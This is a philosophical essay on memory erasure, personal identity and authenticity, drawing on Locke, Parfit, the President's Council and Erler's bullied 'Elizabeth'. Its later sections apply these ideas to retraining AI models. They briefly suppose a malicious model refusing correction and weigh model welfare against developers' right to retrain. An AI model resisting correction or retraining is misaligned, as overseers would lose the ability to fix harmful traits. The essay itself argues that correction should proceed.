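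In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, John Locke based a person's numerical identity on memory. He held that a person extends as far back as he can remember his own thoughts and actions. If the man no longer remembers the dog biting him, then strictly speaking he is not the person it bit, although he is still the person who ate breakfast that morning, because he remembers eating it.

Thomas Reid pointed out in 1785 that Locke's test leads to a contradiction. In his example, a boy is flogged for robbing an orchard, grows up to be an officer, and later becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging, but the general remembers only being the officer and has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general is not the boy. The usual fix is to allow chains of overlapping memories. The bitten man doesn't remember the bite,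 but he remembers last week, when he still did, and that is enough to make him the same person who was bitten.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit added other links to the chain, such as intentions a person later carries out and beliefs, desires and traits that persist. He called such direct links psychological connectedness, which comes in degrees. He suggested that connectedness is strong when a person has at least half as many links from one day to the next as almost everyone has in ordinary life. Overlapping chains of strong connectedness make up psychological continuity.

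One edit might erase the man's memory of the afternoon but leave his character intact. Another might leave all his memories, including the bite, but make him reckless and cruel. On Locke's view, he is still the same person after the second edit, because he can remember everything he could before. On Parfit's view, the first edit breaks only a few of an enormous number of links, while the second breaks many, since his character affected most of what he wanted and planned. If the second edit broke more than half of the links overnight, the result would be a new person with the old one's memories.

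Parfit had no exact way to count the links, and it isn't clear whether caution is one trait or a thousand small tendencies. He thought this mattered less than it seems, because we should care about how much connectedness and continuity remain, and "the same person or not" is too crude a question. On this view, the man has more reason to fear the second edit, whatever the exact count. The amnesic patient D.B. also fits Parfit's view better than Locke's, because he could recall nothing from his life but still had a character his daughter recognised.

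Both edits are routine for AI agents. If the courier firm wipes its agent's memory store but keeps the network, the agent loses its records and keeps its character. Connecting the old store to a new network, as happens whenever a company upgrades the model behind an assistant, preserves every record but may change the agent's character. The firm could also run the old and new networks at the same time, each with a copy of the store. The two resulting agents couldn't both be numerically identical to the earlier one. Parfit used similar cases about people to argue that identity isn't what matters in survival.

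### The case against blunting a memory

*Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics, is a standard reference for the case against altering memories. It focused mainly on propranolol and any stronger drugs that might follow. It cited experiments in which Larry Cahill and colleagues showed people slides accompanied by either a dull story or a tragic one. People normally remember the tragic version in more detail two weeks later. Those given propranolol an hour beforehand found the tragic story just as sad at the time, but two weeks later they remembered it in no more detail than people remembered the dull one.

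The Council imagines a man who witnesses a murder and takes such a drug at once. Later he can recall the killing without pain, and he may come to think it wasn't so terrible. People judge how bad an event was partly by how they feel when they remember it, so a drug that removes the feeling might distort the judgement too. That is possible, but Cahill's experiments tested only memory, not moral judgement. Judges and pathologists also deal calmly with murder for years without coming to think it acceptable.

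The Council's other arguments depend less on psychology. Shortly after a painful event, nobody can know what it will eventually mean to the person who went through it, and some people manage to make a terrible memory part of a life they value. The Council also argues that drugs that numb guilt would weaken conscience. Its example is Lady Macbeth, who would still be a murderer if she were cured of her torment, but would no longer be troubled by her crime. It adds that an attacker may have the strongest interest in dulling the victim's memory.

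The philosopher David DeGrazia complained that such passages don't make clear which kind of identity is at stake. If the Council meant numerical identity, its claim would be hard to believe, and its own description of Lady Macbeth assumes she is the same woman. Its argument makes more sense as a claim about narrative identity and truth, namely that she would be living with a false account of what she had done.

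Kolber replied in *Therapeutic Forgetting*, a 2006 law article, that many of the Council's concerns rest on controversial premises that favour our natural mental abilities without good reason. If the murder witness took no drug and the memory gradually stopped distressing him over five years, hardly anyone would accuse him of living falsely, though he would end up in much the same state as the man who took the drug. Kolber argues that people have a deeply personal interest in controlling their own minds, which entitles them to a certain freedom of memory. He told Gizmodo that people who are well informed about the pros and cons should have some freedom to decide, but that some restrictions might still be justified.

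Each side accepts part of the other's case. The Council said that the new drugs would probably greatly help people with crippling memories, and Kolber accepts that a witness's memories are evidence, which society may have a right to protect. They disagree mostly about ordinary painful memories and how much weight to give a person's own choice.

### When other people need the memory

The Council also argued that memories don't belong only to the person who has them. If every Holocaust survivor had taken a drug to dull the past, each might have suffered less, but everyone else would have lost something indispensable. The Council recognised that this duty to remember falls unfairly on those who suffered most, and said nobody should force them to bear it.

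In *The normativity of memory modification*, Liao and Sandberg (2008) consider truthfulness, appropriate moral reactions, self-knowledge, agency and moral obligations. They conclude that whether to modify a memory is up to the individual, provided that he doesn't harm others or himself in certain ways and has no prima facie duty (one that holds unless something outweighs it) to keep the memory. By this standard, the bitten man may forget the afternoon if he still knows not to reach over a strange dog's bowl and no court needs his testimony. The murder witness should at least wait until the trial is over.

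These conditions are sensible, but they leave much of the dispute to depend on whether living with a false picture of one's past counts as harming oneself. If it does, the Council's objection still applies; otherwise, the conditions rule out very little beyond what the law would already forbid.

Andrea Lavazza argued in *Erasing traumatic memories* (2015) that context and social interests can outweigh personal autonomy. He has also considered memory modification as moral enhancement, a way to make someone behave better. A man who hates a whole group because one member humiliated him might treat the rest more fairly if he lost the memory.

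Combining these two ideas carries a danger. If the interests of society can justify forbidding someone to forget, they might also justify requiring him to. Officials could tell the man with the grudge, even though he had broken no law, that his neighbours would be better off if he had the treatment. The Council mentions that manipulated memory is central to totalitarian societies. It would be much safer to let social interests justify delaying or restricting an edit than to let them justify imposing one.

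### Elizabeth and her cause

*Does memory modification threaten our authenticity?* (2011), by the philosopher Alexandre Erler, sets out four scenarios in which altering a memory might make someone's life inauthentic. *Personality and authenticity in light of the memory-modifying potential of optogenetics* (Zawadzki and Adamczyk, 2021) adapts one of them. In the adapted version, Elizabeth, whose classmates bullied her at school, works full time for an anti-bullying organisation. She still remembers the bullying vividly and envies a friend who has let similar memories go, so she has hers switched off with light, using the method that turned a rat's fear off and on again.

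Whether she would still be living authentically depends on what authenticity requires. On one view, everybody has a largely fixed true self to discover and live by. At the other extreme, Jean-Paul Sartre thought we create ourselves by our choices and that appealing to a fixed self is a way of avoiding this freedom. Zawadzki and Adamczyk use an intermediate position from Jonathan Pugh, Hannah Maslen and Julian Savulescu, on which a new value is authentic if it fits the lasting parts of a person's character and if one can trace how the person came to hold it through a series of intelligible changes.

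By this test, the procedure could do Elizabeth serious damage. Psychologists call memories like hers self-defining, because people return to them often and build their life stories around them. Her story is about someone who suffered and used her suffering to help others. Without the memories, she may no longer feel that she was a victim and may care less about people who are. Zawadzki and Adamczyk imagine her leaving for a better-paid job at a financial institution. Her new values wouldn't have developed from her old ones through reflection, and she would judge the change by the new ones.

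Zawadzki and Adamczyk then argue the other side almost as well. Elizabeth would still know where she works, and probably that she is a compassionate person, since people with amnesia can often describe their own traits. She could use this knowledge to rebuild her story. Even if she lost that knowledge, she might still have what they call a free-floating disposition to help victims. She would want to protect a bullied child without knowing why, and would have to learn about her own character by watching what she did, much as she does with other people. They think she would be inauthentic during that time but could recover.

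They conclude that present science can't determine which of these would happen. The evidence from people slightly favours the second. The firefighter students and the amnesic patients all kept attitudes after losing the grounds for them, though the patients held theirs less strongly. But no experiment has followed a commitment like Elizabeth's for years. She might well stay in her job and care about it a little less.

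### More than one way to be authentic

In the commentary *Optogenetic memory modification and the many facets of authenticity*, Erler (2021) objected that Zawadzki and Adamczyk had treated authenticity as a kind of autonomy, or living by one's own values. Authenticity can also mean living truthfully, which requires a mostly accurate grasp of one's circumstances and past. Someone might erase an important memory in full agreement with her values and then live a happier but less truthful life.

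Erler also separates both of these from self-corruption, a change for the worse. If Elizabeth gives up helping victims in order to make money, it may bother us partly because she has become more selfish. One can test this by imagining an edit that turned one of her bullies into a kind man. His kindness might be no more authentic than her new ambition, but few people would want him changed back.

Erasure would take away Elizabeth's knowledge that other children bullied her for years. She may misremember who said what in the playground, but she is right about the bullying, so the unreliability of ordinary memory is a weak reply to the demand for truthful living in her case. It would help more to let her keep the fact without the experience, in a written record like the one a LessWrong contributor suggested for survivors of torture. That would give her a largely truthful picture of her life,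 though a thinner one.

Keeping the bare fact of the experience would also answer part of a question Erler raises about what other people owe Elizabeth. Once she has chosen to forget, her friends might have a duty not to remind her, which would limit what they could say. Or they might have the opposite duty, to make sure she doesn't completely lose an experience that made her who she was. If she has kept the bare fact, they at least don't have to lie to her.

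Other commentators doubted that the case could arise. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues pointed to the risks of genetic modification, brain implants and heat damage. Lavazza argued that an autobiographical memory is connected to many other mental states, and Kristin Kostick and Gabriel Lázaro-Muñoz argued that the brain stores such memories redundantly. For either reason, it may be impossible to erase one selectively. In a reply, Adamczyk and Zawadzki (2021) agreed that nobody is likely to use optogenetics this way soon. But they thought that disrupting part of a memory might be enough to change its effects, as propranolol seems to have done for some PTSD patients. Those results are poor support for the case of Elizabeth, because the patients still remembered their traumas and so kept the material for their life stories.

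Lavazza's point also gives some reason for hope. If Elizabeth's memories have become connected to her beliefs, friendships and habits, those connections will make the memories harder to remove but also make her values more likely to survive the attempt. Adamczyk and Zawadzki lacked the space to answer the commentators who questioned why authenticity is valuable.

### Changing an artificial mind

Changing a language model could wrong it only if the model had moral status, meaning that what happens to it matters for its own sake. Otherwise, changing it would wrong it no more than changing the figures wrongs a spreadsheet. The ability to suffer is the usual example of something that would give a model this status, and it is unknown whether any current model can suffer.

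In *Is There a Tension between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argue that developers who want a safe system may restrict it, watch it, deceive it in tests and alter it, each of which would raise ethical questions if done to a human or an animal. They conclude that there is a moderately strong tension between safety and welfare, and recommend looking for measures that serve both. Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad make a similar argument in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2024), using an imagined system called Emma. If Emma deserves moral consideration, then training her until she wants what her developers want looks uncomfortably like brainwashing.

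The simplest reply is that a model may not be someone who can be brainwashed. That is a good reason not to let a doubtful harm to a model outweigh a likely harm to people, but a weaker reason to ignore the question, since some precautions take very little effort. For example, a developer can store the old weights so that an alteration need not destroy anything permanently.

A second reply is that training has to produce some character. Before training, a network's weights are random numbers, so there is no earlier Emma with values of her own for the developers to override. Her character wouldn't be more authentic if it were left to chance and determined by the mixture of text in her training data. This seems right about the first round of training, and it means that shaping a character can't be wrong in itself, any more than bringing up a child is. But the reply doesn't cover a later decision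 to change a character that has already settled. Developers often retrain a model after releasing it, and the analogy with an upbringing gets weaker with every round.

Leaving a bad trait in a model can also harm people, who certainly have moral status. A driver who trusts a flattering model may have an accident, and a malicious model may talk someone into a crime. Society usually restricts what a dangerous person can do without claiming a right to rewrite his character. Developers could similarly filter a model's output or steer it along a persona vector instead of retraining it. But if these measures don't protect people well enough, it is hard to argue that uncertainty about the model's welfare should prevent a correction.

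In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it is uncertain about Claude's moral status. It allows Claude to express disagreement but asks it not to undermine legitimate human efforts to correct or retrain it. In November 2025, Anthropic had promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, with rare exceptions. Anthropic thus treats its models as more than mere tools, but it is judging its own conduct towards something it sells.

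### Consent when the edit changes the one who consents

Erler points out that if Elizabeth's deepest values approved of giving up some of her commitment for peace of mind, the issue would become informed consent. But she can't be well informed because, as Zawadzki and Adamczyk themselves say, nobody can be certain whether erasing a traumatic memory would change a person's values. She could agree to take the risk, as patients do before new kinds of surgery, but her doctors couldn't tell her how large it was.

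The drugs that worried the Council make the problem harder, because someone would have to take them during or soon after the event, before anybody could tell whether she would develop PTSD. If she stayed well, nobody would know whether the drug was the reason. A person who has had nightmares for ten years is in a much better position to consent, because she knows what she wants to be rid of.

Asking for approval afterwards doesn't help much. Elizabeth, like the courier agent that stopped counting injuries, would judge the edit by the values it had left her with. An edit whose only effect was to make people pleased with it would get perfect ratings. Regret would be more informative, because she would be objecting despite the edit's effect on her values.

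Parfit described a young Russian nobleman who tries to bind his later self. The nobleman has socialist ideals, expects to inherit a large estate and means to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. She may feel that only the young man she made the promise to could release her from it, and that he no longer exists.

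Elizabeth could make a similar arrangement before her procedure. Zawadzki and Adamczyk suggest that people close to her might judge whether she had lost the values they once shared and, if so, decide to have her memories switched back on. Pugh and his colleagues would object to this as indirect paternalism. It would be less paternalistic if Elizabeth had asked for it, but her friends might then have to restore memories of years of abuse to a contented woman who was begging them not to. Restoring the memories might not even work, since by then they could seem to her like someone else's. It would be better for her to give her friends permission to tell her what she had forgotten, and to decide for herself whether to restore it.

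An artificial mind can't consent to its first training because it doesn't exist yet, and any consent it gives later is partly a product of that training. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman argue that an AI system with moral status that can give informed consent shouldn't have to work without it, but they warn that consent is not a reliable safeguard when someone has engineered the system to give it. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic likewise says it does not count Claude's agreement with the document as strong evidence that the document is right, because Claude was trained on it.

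For a later correction, the courier firm could at least ask the model it already has. A sycophantic model would probably agree to become less sycophantic, because it agrees with everything, while a malicious model might refuse out of the malice the firm wants to correct. In both cases, the answer would mostly reflect the trait. The firm would learn more from an answer the trait can't explain, such as a clear objection from the sycophantic model.
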